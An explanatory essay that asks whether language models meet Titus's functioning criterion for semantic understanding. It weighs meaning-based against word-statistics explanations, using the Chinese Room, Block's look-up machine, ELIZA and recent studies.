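# Whether language models meet a functioning criterion for semantic understanding

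## The question and the terms it is asked in

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. One example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the input "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it correctly outputs "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this example to study what happens inside the model between input and output.

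One explanation of the output is based on what the words mean. In this explanation, something inside the model represents the facts that "Dallas" names a city, that the city is in Texas, and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and it leads from each fact to the next. A rival explanation relies only on how words tend to occur. "Dallas", "state", "capital" and "Austin" often appear near one another in the large amount of writing about Texas and its cities, and a program that had learned these patterns would output "Austin" even if nothing inside it stood for a city or a state.

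The crudest version of the rival explanation is memorisation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the same research for general readers, describes a "regurgitating" model that met the question and its answer in training and repeats the answer without any grip on how Dallas, Texas and Austin hang together. But the rival explanation does not need memorisation. A program could also reach "Austin" in several steps, with each step resting on word patterns alone. (When Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found evidence of a two-step route running alongside a shortcut.)

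Both explanations fit the output. The dispute is over whether the best causal explanation of it involves properties to do with meaning or properties to do with the occurrence of words. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus framed the question this way. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024), she argued that word occurrence is the better explanation for the language models of the time, and that those models therefore probably lack semantic understanding.

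### What "semantic understanding" means here

Titus works on the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence. She earned her doctorate at Rutgers in 2014 and then taught at the University of Pennsylvania, according to a University of Colorado Boulder biography that uses her earlier name, Lisa Miracchi. She later had a tenured post at the University of Denver and has worked on AI policy at Meta since 2024, according to ConnectSafely. The journal *Cognitive Systems Research* received her paper in February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it online that September, ahead of the 2024 volume. She expected more advanced models to exist by the time it came out but thought her arguments would still largely apply to them.

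"Semantic understanding" is a technical term that Titus explains through everyday questions, such as whether a chatbot knows what it is saying and whether it is actually talking with the user. For her, the core question is whether a system's responses reflect a sensitivity to the meaning of the text. When a program summarises an article, for example, the question is whether the article's meaning shapes the summary or the program merely produces text that looks like a summary. She takes it for granted that people and many other animals have semantic understanding, and that laptops, toasters, bacteria and trees do not. Her argument relies on a necessary condition for semantic understanding, the functioning criterion, which requires that the meanings of a system's internal states help to causally explain what the system does.

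Whether a language model understands is a separate question from whether it is conscious. People easily confuse the two, as they did in 2022 in the public argument over a Google engineer's claim that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Titus takes no position on whether understanding requires consciousness or bodily interaction with the world. If it requires either, a system could meet her criterion and still lack understanding. Either way, a system that failed the criterion would lack understanding, provided the criterion is necessary.

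### How a language model produces a word

Before a language model processes text, the text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This keeps the model's vocabulary to a manageable size, but the splits need not fall where a reader would make them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". For GPT-3, the number 940 is a single token, while 941 is two, "9" and "41".

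Developers train the model to predict the next token. They begin with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that its first predictions are no better than chance. Then they feed it sequences from a very large collection of books, articles, websites and computer code. For the sequence "The cat is on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the next token in the source was "mat", the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly so that "mat" would have received a higher probability. In symbols, the model computes

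P(next token | all the tokens before it)

and training lowers the quantity −log P for the token that actually came next. That quantity is zero when the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. After billions of such steps the model predicts well across most of the kinds of text in the collection.

That formula does not include truth or meaning, and the procedure scores a prediction only by its match with the source text. Millière and Buckner argue that it does not follow that a model can contain only word statistics. In their view, the objective determines what training rewards, but which mechanisms a model acquires during training is at least partly an empirical question, and often one cannot settle it by reflecting on the objective or the design.

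Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and the layers between them (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) process each position separately. The numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text are called activations. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with each input. In the Dallas example, attention layers can bring information forward from "Dallas", "state" and "capital", so that the activations at the final word, "is", depend on those words. The model turns the activations at the last position into a probability for each possible next token, one token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

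"Attention" is an engineering term. Titus puts an asterisk after such words ("attention\*", "learning\*", "knowledge\*") whenever she uses them in the technical sense, because part of the dispute is whether they have much to do with attention, learning or knowledge in people. The same caution applies to "predict".

A model with only this training continues the text it receives, and nothing in the training specifically favors continuations that are true or useful. Developers therefore give most publicly used models a second round of training. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several responses to the same request, and developers use the rankings to train a separate "reward model" that scores responses. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI made ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 in this way, and also trained it on example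 conversations written by people. Next-token prediction is therefore only part of how a chatbot is trained, but Titus's argument rests mostly on that part.

### The systems Titus had in view

Her argument covers more than chatbots, and more than next-token predictors:

- Word2Vec, from 2013, learns one vector for each word in its vocabulary by training on the prediction of nearby words. It writes no text. The word "bank" has the same vector beside "river" as beside "loan", whereas in a transformer the activations for "bank" vary with its surroundings.
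- BERT, a transformer from 2018, learns to fill gaps, as in "The cat [BLANK] on the mat", and can draw on the words after the gap as well as those before it.
- GPT-3 is a next-token predictor of the kind described above.
- ChatGPT, in its first version, is a descendant of GPT-3 with the further training from human feedback.
- DALL-E produces images from captions, after training on images paired with text.

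According to Titus, these systems all rely on statistics-of-occurrence properties, such as how often two words appear together, how similar the positions of two words are across a body of text, how likely a word is to follow a given string, and how likely an image is to belong with a caption. She calls them "Statistics-of-Occurrence Models" rather than "large language models" because she is not objecting to their size or the amount of their data.

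### Formal and semantic properties, vehicles and contents

A property of an expression is formal if one can specify it mathematically, or by its role in a procedure, without mentioning what anything means. Formal properties include statistics about where and how often an expression occurs. For example, "Austin" has six letters and often follows "the capital of Texas is", and someone who knew no English could establish both facts by counting. Semantic properties concern what an expression means or refers to, and how its meaning relates to the meanings of other expressions. Examples are that "Austin" names a city and that "physician" means roughly the same as "doctor".

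The same distinction applies inside a machine. A pattern of activations has formal properties, such as the size of each number in it or its distance from another pattern. It may also have semantic properties, if it stands for something. Philosophers call a thing that stands for something a vehicle, and what it stands for its content. On a road map, the vehicle is a line of ink and the content is a road. If a pattern of activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku stands for Texas, the pattern is the vehicle and Texas is the content. One can describe a vehicle completely without mentioning its content.

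Titus allows, for the purposes of her paper, that a system can pass her test even if only formal properties ultimately drive it, so long as its states have contents and the way one state leads to another respects those contents. She does not argue that because a computer runs on the formal properties of its vehicles, those properties are always the better explanation and no program could ever understand anything. Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the "Redescription Fallacy". The fallacy is to conclude that a system cannot have some capacity merely because its operations can also be described in more basic terms, as if a piano could not produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings.

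A language model does arithmetic whether or not it understands meaning. The question is whether that arithmetic is sensitive to what words are about or only to where they tend to appear.

### Carrying information and representing

Word2Vec shows why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Researchers test its vectors with analogies: Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to what? They solve

vec(Switzerland) − vec(Swiss) = vec(Cambodia) − *x*

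for *x*, and take as the model's answer the word whose vector points in the direction closest to *x*. If that word is "Cambodian", the answer counts as correct. Titus reports that on the test set of Word2Vec's developers, one version of the system got 55 per cent of the questions about meaning right and 59 per cent of those about grammar. Some critics think that the method flatters the model, because "Cambodian" may simply be the nearest neighbour of "Cambodia" and would then come out as the answer whatever the relation between "Switzerland" and "Swiss". Even so, Titus grants that the vectors carry information about countries and nationalities.

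In her sense, an internal state carries information about something when the two correlate reliably enough, whether or not the system uses that information. For example, a tree's rings carry information about its age, even though the tree does not use that information.

A state represents something when it carries information about it, the system uses the state for that information, and the state can be inaccurate. A car's fuel gauge meets all three conditions. Its reading varies with the level in the tank, the driver relies on it for that reason, and the reading is wrong if the gauge sticks at "full" while the tank empties. Philosophers disagree about the details, and some also require the right sort of causal connection between the state and what it represents. Titus leaves most of that debate aside and concentrates on use.

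Suppose a pattern of activations appears in a model whenever the text concerns Texas. The pattern then carries information about Texas, so an outside observer could use it to identify the topic. If later layers don't use the pattern to produce "Austin", it only carries information, as the tree rings do. It begins to look like a representation if those layers use it to choose which capital to name. The pattern can then also be wrong. For example, there is a smaller Dallas in Georgia, and if a passage about that town produced the Texas pattern, the model might output "Austin" when the correct answer was "Atlanta".

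### The two hypotheses

Titus uses the term "meaning-semblant behaviour" for output that looks to a human as if it came from understanding, whatever produced it. She sets out two hypotheses about language models that produce such output.

The Semantic Hypothesis is the claim that one can rightly attribute some form of semantic understanding, or the grounds of it, to language models.

The Statistical Hypothesis is the claim that a model's meaningful-looking output comes only from sensitivity to word statistics, which correlate with meaning because people use words meaningfully.

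Titus (2023) holds that people and many animals are causally sensitive to the meanings of words, while ChatGPT is plausibly sensitive only to which words occur together. She stated this view in *What does ChatGPT Understand?*, the abstract of a talk from the month after her paper appeared.

The phrase "or the grounds of it" makes the Semantic Hypothesis fairly easy to satisfy, because it covers a model that falls short of understanding but contains the sort of mechanism on which understanding could rest. Both sides accept that language models are sensitive to word statistics and that their internal states carry a good deal of information about meaning. The word "only" makes the Statistical Hypothesis demanding, because it adds that this information has no independent effect on the output. The hypothesis would be false of any model whose output depended even partly on what its internal states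 mean.

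## Why meaningful-looking behaviour does not settle it

People who think that a chatbot understands them usually think so because of what it writes. Titus grants that the writing is impressive, but denies that it settles the question. Her reason comes from an older dispute about behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just a matter of behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Critics pointed out that someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if she also believes that it is an ice cream, so no behaviour goes with the desire alone. The wider lesson is that behaviour underdetermines what is going on inside. Applied to understanding, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

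1. Different internal structures can produce the same behaviour.
2. Whether a system understands depends partly on its internal structure, and at least one structure that could produce the right behaviour would not amount to understanding.
3. So behaviour alone does not establish understanding.

The first premise is easy to accept. Two pocket calculators may both answer "144" to "12 × 12" even though one multiplies the numbers and the other looks up the answer in a stored table.

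The second premise needs both of its halves, because a difference in structure alone proves nothing. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from ours. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. The argument therefore needs an example of a structure that produces the right behaviour but clearly falls short.

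The conclusion can also mean either that behaviour does not guarantee understanding or that behaviour is poor evidence of it. A wet street does not guarantee that it has rained, since someone may have hosed it down, but it is usually good evidence of rain. The two best-known examples in this debate support only the claim that behaviour does not guarantee understanding.

### The Chinese Room and the look-up table

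John Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer "no" when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although the story does not say whether he did.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which symbols to pass out in response to which others. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and the symbols he passes out the answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and both sets of answers look equally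 good to the people outside. Searle thought it obvious that he would understand the English stories but none of the Chinese ones.

If Searle was right, the room is the example that the argument needs. But he was making a stronger claim, that no program is sufficient for understanding, whatever its formal principles, because a person could follow it and understand nothing. He wrote that the possibility of two machines matching in input and output while working on different formal principles was "not the point at all". Titus does not need such a strong claim. A program whose states had contents, and whose steps respected those contents, could meet her functioning criterion, and Searle would still deny that running it was enough for understanding. The room therefore does not support her view that language models fail the criterion.

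Searle's claim that the room contains no understanding is also open to doubt. According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. This answer assumes that if the man does not understand, no process within him does either, which is close to what the systems reply disputes.

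The Chinese Room example also leaves the rule book's contents almost entirely unspecified. The popular Nonzero essay *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* uses this gap to argue that language models defeat the argument. The man's rules turn strings of symbols directly into other strings. A language model instead gives each word a position in a space of thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" lies closer to "boot" than to "tree", and uses those positions to produce its replies. This difference is a good reason not to apply a verdict about the man to a language model. But it does not show that the model understands, because words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, so a map of where words occur would also put "shoe" near "boot".

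Block's example is cleaner because he specified the inside of his machine completely. He wanted to refute the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the ability to reply sensibly to anything one is asked. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite, since English has a finite number of words. Block imagines a large and clever team picking out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would, and recording them on tape.

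When the questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the strings on the tape that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of those. It would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but in Block's judgement it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant.

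*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that were right, the machine would not be a case of the right behaviour with the wrong structure. One difference in behaviour is that the machine has an upper limit on how long it can keep a conversation going. Block answered that people have a limit too, because they die, and that the programmers could in principle record conversations as long as a human life. A critic who replies that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory is appealing to mental mechanisms, which a behaviourist may not do.

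### The size of the table, and what is left without it

The standard objection is that nobody could build such a machine. For an hour-long test, Block allowed 100 sentences of 20 words each and assumed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of that length, an admittedly arbitrary figure. This gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings.

The numbers become impossible much sooner than that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings of 20 tokens is

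50,000^20 = (5 × 10^4)^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93,

or about 10^94. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table with one row for each string would have to fit about 10^14 rows onto every atom. And 20 tokens is only about a sentence. A table could leave out the gibberish, which is most of it, but this does not help for long. On Block's figure of 10^15 meaningful sentences, there are already 10^90 strings of six sentences. No real language model is a full look-up table.

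Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is. That reply is fair for his purpose. He also considered revising the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly without runaway growth in the resources needed. He pointed out that anyone who adopts this definition has accepted his main point, since it sets a condition on how the machine works inside.

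The size of the table does matter for actual models, because it rules out look-up as an explanation of their behaviour as a whole. Look-up could still explain particular answers, since a model can store some answers without storing all of them. Millière and Buckner cite research in which neural networks memorised the labels of millions of items, even though the labels were random and there was no principle to learn. They also mention lawsuits over long passages of copyrighted text that language models reproduced word for word. They suggest treating "it is only a look-up table" as a null hypothesis that evidence has to rule out. They think the evidence does rule it out, because models also blend patterns from their training into new text.

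Producing new text is not evidence of sensitivity to meaning. A program that stores only how often each token follows each other token can write sentences that nobody has written before and assign a probability to a string of any length. With 50,000 tokens, it needs 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion numbers, which fit on an ordinary hard drive. Its text would be poor, but it is neither a look-up table of sentences nor sensitive to what any word means. A transformer uses far richer patterns over far longer stretches of text. Its compactness and its ability to write new sentences show that it has found regularities, but these could be regularities of meaning or of word occurrence.

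Block also imagined a computer that predicts what someone's fingers will type by calculating the paths of all the elementary particles in that person's body. Unlike the tape machine, it stores no conversations, and it could run for ten years on the same equations as for an hour. Block thought it arguable that this machine is not intelligent either, because when the person is doing philosophy, the machine is only computing particle paths to mimic it. Intuitions are less firm here than about the tape machine, and someone who thinks that a perfect simulation of a brain would understand will not share Block's intuition.

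### People, animals and language models

If behaviour does not establish understanding, it may seem that nobody can know that other people understand anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists the "other minds reply" among the six standard replies to Searle. According to this reply, people attribute understanding to one another based on behaviour, so they ought to do the same for a machine that behaves equally well.

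Titus answers that our evidence about other people includes more than their behaviour. We see a vast amount of behaviour, in every kind of situation, but each person also knows from her own case that such behaviour can come from understanding. People also have similar brains and bodies, so no one has reason to suppose that she is built differently from everybody else. The hypothesis that only one human being has a mind is therefore a bad explanation of the evidence.

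The support for animals is weaker but of the same kind. Researchers have gradually found that explanations that leave out understanding do not account for what many animals do, and evolution and neuroscience give reason to expect that animal brains work somewhat like ours. When an animal's brain is less like ours, as with octopuses, researchers often ask for stronger behavioural evidence. The behavioural evidence Titus requires therefore depends on the background evidence, and the standard is not raised specially for machines.

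Language models have much less of this background. In 2023 people mostly interacted with them through typed text and pictures on a screen. Companies have since loosened that limit by connecting the models to cameras, among other things. But models share no evolutionary history with people, and their builders selected them for success at predicting human text. The last point weakens the inference most, because it supplies a specific alternative explanation, the Statistical Hypothesis, which is not available for a dog.

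There is also evidence that people attribute minds too readily. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist with a few tricks. In Block's account, it searched the input for key words in order of rank. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" could bring the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It swapped "you" and "me", and when it found no key word, it could return to an earlier remark, such as one about a boyfriend. One version took about 200 lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

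Later psychology gives some idea of why this happens. Titus cites Morewedge and colleagues (2007), who found that people attributed more mind to robots that acted quickly, and Epley and colleagues (2007), who argued that a wish for social contact makes people more likely to see human traits in things. Neither factor has any bearing on whether a machine understands, so a strong impression of being understood is weaker evidence than it seems. These findings do not show, however, that anyone is wrong about a particular language model.

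### The case for trusting what we observe

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject this approach. They argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. They start from simple observation, claiming that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then infer the rest from ordinary links between mental states. Anything that understands an English question knows what the words mean, anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering, they argue, is also an action, and actions come with intentions, which come with goals.

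Cappelen and Dever answer objections to the starting point by arguing that people are extraordinarily good at telling things with minds from things without them. They put the success rate at well over 99 per cent, since hardly anyone treats one in a hundred refrigerators as having beliefs, or one in a hundred people as lacking them. They regard ELIZA as a minor exception. In one transcript, a company vice-president who did not know he was talking to the program wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. Cappelen and Dever trust considered judgement after long exposure, and hundreds of millions of people have now had long exposure to ChatGPT and its rivals, knowing that these are not biological creatures.

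Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence of understanding, not as understanding itself, so their view is not behaviourism, and the room and the tape machine do not refute it. If Jones is standing over a corpse holding a knife, it is reasonable to think he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. Similarly, an imaginary machine that replies sensibly without understanding shows only that the evidence could mislead, which everyone already knew. They add that a few philosophers' reactions to a strange story are very weak evidence compared with billions of real conversations.

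They also think it is a mistake to start with a theory of understanding. Biologists found frogs long before anyone had a theory of what makes something a frog. Mandarin speakers can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by talking to her, even if linguists don't agree on what a language is. On this view, a criterion like Titus's should be judged against clear cases of understanding, and ChatGPT is one of them.

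Cappelen and Dever also expect little from examining a model's internals. A speaker might produce sentences using rough shortcuts that she has adjusted over the years to fit her community's grammar. They would count her as following the rules of that grammar, even if a scan of her brain as she spoke would find only the shortcuts. So a failure to find reasoning steps inside a model would not show that it does not reason. Positive findings would not settle the matter either. Suppose researchers identify a unit in an image classifier that responds most strongly to a pattern that looks to them like a dog's snout. The pattern is a set of pixels that the researchers call a snout, and something further has to make it represent snouts for the system. They allow that such evidence might help, but only when combined with philosophical argument.

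This last demand is fair, and Titus makes a version of it herself when she separates carrying information from representing. The argument from observation is weaker. A success rate of 99 per cent applies only to the kind of case in which it was established. Until a few years ago, only people could hold a long and sensible conversation on any topic. Someone who judged by fluent conversation would have been right every time, whether she was detecting minds or only detecting people. Cappelen and Dever concede in a note that if people detect minds by way of something else that usually accompanies them, the method should not be expected to work where one occurs without the other. They reply that readers happily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But authors stipulate that those creatures have minds, so the readers are not detecting anything.

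The comparison with Jones has the same weakness. The knife is strong evidence against him because innocent people rarely stand over corpses holding one. If he were an actor on a film set, the same sight would be almost worthless as evidence. Similarly, a language model's sensible text is almost worthless as evidence of understanding if word patterns alone would lead the model to produce it, as the Statistical Hypothesis claims.

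### What more behaviour could add

The point can be put in terms of probability. Let U be the Semantic Hypothesis, S the Statistical Hypothesis, and B some piece of behaviour. Then

P(U | B) / P(S | B) = P(U) / P(S) × P(B | U) / P(B | S).

The left-hand side is the odds of one hypothesis against the other after seeing the behaviour. The last fraction is how much more likely the behaviour is if the Semantic Hypothesis is true. Suppose, for illustration, that a good summary of an article has a probability of 0.95 under U and 0.90 under S. The fraction is then about 1.06, and the odds hardly change. A thousand more summaries would not multiply the odds by 1.06 a thousand times, because if word patterns are enough for a model to produce the first hundred, they are probably enough for most of the rest.

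No one has measured these probabilities, and here Cappelen and Dever have a better objection. Saying that word statistics fully explain what a model does is a very large claim, and they know of nobody who can derive a model's answers from such statistics. If S does not predict the behaviour, the fraction could be much greater than 1. Titus argues that S is simple and shows how it would account for a few examples, such as analogies between word vectors. The disagreement about behaviour is really about whether her explanation extends to everything newer models can do, which is an open question.

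Success on familiar tests does little to settle whether language models understand meaning. Millière and Buckner report a 2023 study in which GPT-4 passed for human at least 30 per cent of the time in a two-person version of the Turing test, the level that Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that machines would reach. But a model trained on human writing should sound human whether or not it understands what it writes, so the result is weak evidence of understanding.

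Failures can be more informative when they follow a pattern. Nonzero describes a model that correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. To someone who understands "mother" and "son", both questions rely on the same fact. But writers name the actor before his mother far more often than the reverse, a difference that would matter to a system tracking word order.

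Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked systematically for gaps between defining a concept and using it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time, but often failed when they had to recognise, produce or edit examples of the same concepts. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Examiners can test students by asking for definitions because people who can define a concept can usually apply it. The results weaken that inference for the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, though later models may do better.

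Cappelen and Dever warn against concluding that a system has no mind because it performs poorly. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, and adults make systematic reasoning errors, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. The warning is fair, since a model that cannot apply one concept may still understand another, and a gap between defining a concept and applying it might reflect partial understanding. But the kind of error matters as well as the number. Errors that depend on how common a phrase is, rather than on how hard the idea is, are more likely under S than under U. Success where word patterns point to the wrong answer would be more likely under U.

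Behaviour can therefore still be evidence, provided that the two hypotheses predict different results. Such tests are hard to design because the training text is so large that few people know which patterns it contains. Passing one would rule out only the structures that could not have produced that result. Finding out which of the remaining structures a model has would require changing something inside it and observing the effect on its output.

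## The functioning criterion and whether it is necessary

Titus proposes a functioning criterion for what would count as finding understanding inside a system. On her account, if a system has semantic understanding, then relations of meaning among its contentful states and processes can causally explain how it works. She adds that this functioning "typically drives the evolution of these states and processes", along with the system's overt behaviour.

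### What a system has to do to meet it

The system must have states with content. If nothing inside a model stands for Texas, then content about Texas can't help explain why the model answers "Austin".

Relations among the contents must then explain how the system gets from one state to the next. Suppose that Ann reads that Moby is a whale, remembers that whales are mammals and concludes that Moby is a mammal. The contents of the first two thoughts explain her conclusion because together they imply it. Now suppose that thinking about whales makes her think about Wales. Both thoughts have content, but she gets from one to the other because the two words sound alike, which is a fact about the vehicles. Only steps like the one about Moby help a system to meet the criterion.

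Such steps must also typically drive the system's internal processes and its behaviour. If a model's states followed one another as sensibly as Ann's thoughts about Moby but had no effect on the text it wrote, it would fail the criterion. The word "typically" allows for lapses. Ann's thoughts can drift from whales to Wales, or she can say "fine, thanks" without considering how she is, and she still understands English.

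Titus thinks that understanding fundamentally has to do with reasoning and agency, and that language is only one of the ways it shows. For example, when her daughter smiles back at her, she takes the smile to reflect the girl's recognition of Titus as a parent and of what Titus has just done.

She offers a criterion rather than a definition because understanding may have further conditions, such as consciousness. In a note, she says she favours a stricter account of sensitivity to meaning than the one in her paper, but uses the weaker one because it is widely accepted. Using the weaker account strengthens a negative verdict, since a system that fails the weaker test would also fail the stricter one. However, a model could pass the test in her paper without meeting the stricter account she favours.

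### A comparison of explanations

Titus avoids most of the debate about what makes an internal state a representation by making her criterion comparative. For her purposes, a system meets it if the best causal explanation of its behavior attributes natural-language semantic properties, rather than properties of some other kind, to its internal states.

Settling a comparison of this sort does not require a full theory of either property. Suppose that in a shop every tin of tomatoes has a red label and every tin of beans a blue one, and a new assistant stacks the tomatoes together. He may be sorting by contents or by label colour. To find out, the manager can hand him tomatoes with a blue label, and she does not need a theory of what makes something a tomato to do so. Meaning and word occurrence are correlated in much the same way in ordinary text, although separating them is far harder than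 changing a label.

Titus uses "natural-language" to require states whose contents match what the words mean, so that they are about cities or mothers and not the frequency of "city" or "mother". A model could contain a state that represents how often a certain word follows "the", and that state might influence the output because of what it represents, but its content would be about text rather than what the words mean.

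The comparison also has two problems. The phrase "rather than" suggests that only one explanation is correct, but the assistant might go by colour when he is busy and read the labels when he is not. And which explanation is best depends partly on how one weighs simplicity, which Titus counts in favour of word statistics. The original criterion is about what actually causes the system's behaviour, and a simple explanation can be the more reasonable one to accept on the evidence and still be false.

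### Why contents have to do something

Titus argues that the criterion is necessary because part of understanding is reasoning and behaving in meaningful ways. It is hard to call a system's behaviour meaningful if the contents of its states do not feature prominently in an explanation of that behaviour.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues share this intuition in *Machine understanding* (2026), a review that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and AI. They consider a person who often misapplies Newton's law of gravitation. They suggest that we might be reluctant to say she understands the law even if research showed that her brain encodes information corresponding to it.

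However, the argument supports less than the full criterion. If contents that explain nothing cannot be understanding, then contents must explain some of what a system does, but it doesn't follow that they must drive most of it. Someone could accept the argument and still hold that a system understands a little when its contents only occasionally affect what it does. The word "typically" therefore needs a separate defence, which Titus does not give.

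### A thermostat, a phrasebook user and a sleeping surgeon

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. The strip's shape represents the temperature in the same modest sense as a fuel gauge represents the level of petrol. But the thermostat has hardly any other contents for this one to relate to, and the bending of the metal completely explains the switching, so the thermostat fails the functioning criterion. Even if it passed, this would not count against Titus, because she does not claim that passing is enough for semantic understanding.

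A phrasebook user is harder to classify. Ann, who knows no Portuguese, wants to find the station in Lisbon. She looks up "Where is the station?" and reads out the line printed beside it, "Onde fica a estação?" Meaning does explain her behaviour, since she chose the line for what it means. But the contents of her English thoughts drive that behaviour. She doesn't know which Portuguese word means "station", so she couldn't replace it with the word for "beach". She meets the criterion for English and for the task of finding the station, but not for Portuguese.

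A verdict therefore has to specify what the system is supposed to understand. Chen and colleagues' framework does this by giving every question the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target. They also distinguish kinds of S, such as language models as a class, a single trained system like GPT-4, and GPT-4 with access to the internet. Titus's conclusion is about a class, whereas an experiment on a model's internals examines one trained system at a time.

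A sleeping surgeon understands anatomy, although her knowledge of it is not guiding anything she does. To include her, the criterion must be about how a system functions when it is active. Her knowledge would guide her if someone woke her and put her in an operating theatre. The same reading covers a paralysed patient who follows every word around him but cannot reply, since his thoughts still respond to what he hears, and his words would too if he could speak. It also covers a language model between requests, when it has stored parameters but no activations. The disposition must rest on a structure that the system already has, so Ann does not understand Portuguese merely because she would speak it if she took lessons for three years.

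### Whether abilities are enough

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two families. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in a system's internal features, such as certain representations or algorithms. On ability-based accounts, it consists in what the system can do, whatever produces the performance. A pure ability-based account rejects the criterion altogether, because it does not require contents to drive anything.

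Chen and colleagues compare the two families with a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite set of observations and returns the matching one. EQUATION computes

d = ½ × g × t²,

where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Because EQUATION ignores air resistance, it gets only 76 per cent of the answers right on a certain test, while LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent. A "Dr Benchmark", who thinks that test performance at least partly constitutes understanding, could conclude that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. A "Dr Decode" could prefer EQUATION because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time. They can agree on every fact and still disagree.

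An ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP, since it can count performance on new cases. LOOK-UP fails when given a time that is missing from its table, and EQUATION does not. Ability-based and functioning-based accounts therefore often reach the same verdict. They disagree about a system like Block's tape machine, which would perform as well as a person on everything anyone could ask in an hour. People who think this machine understands nothing have a reason to look for a condition on internal functioning, but Titus's argument offers little to persuade anyone who doesn't share that judgement.

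The two programs also show why Titus asks about relations among contents. If we change *g* in EQUATION from 9.8 to 1.6 metres per second squared, roughly the Moon's value, the answer for two seconds drops from 19.6 metres to 3.2, the answer for three seconds from 44.1 to 7.2, and every other answer changes to match. If we change LOOK-UP's entry for two seconds, its entry for three stays the same. Each entry has content because it records how far something fell, but the entries do not affect one another. The way distance depends on gravity and time therefore helps explain what EQUATION does in a way that it does not for LOOK-UP. This hardly shows that EQUATION understands gravity, and the criterion does not imply that it does.

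### Words that refer without being understood

Chen and colleagues allow for requirements beyond either family, including that a system have the right history. Other philosophers use history to argue that a model's words can be meaningful whatever goes on inside it. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether those words can refer to things in the world. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In a critical reply, *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) summarise the idea with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. The name "Peano" refers to the mathematician because an unbroken chain of uses links each occurrence of the name to him. A speaker can join the chain while knowing almost nothing about Peano, and a model that learned the name from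 people's writing might join it too. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the history of the text may be enough to connect a model's words with the world, even though the model does not interact with the world as people do.

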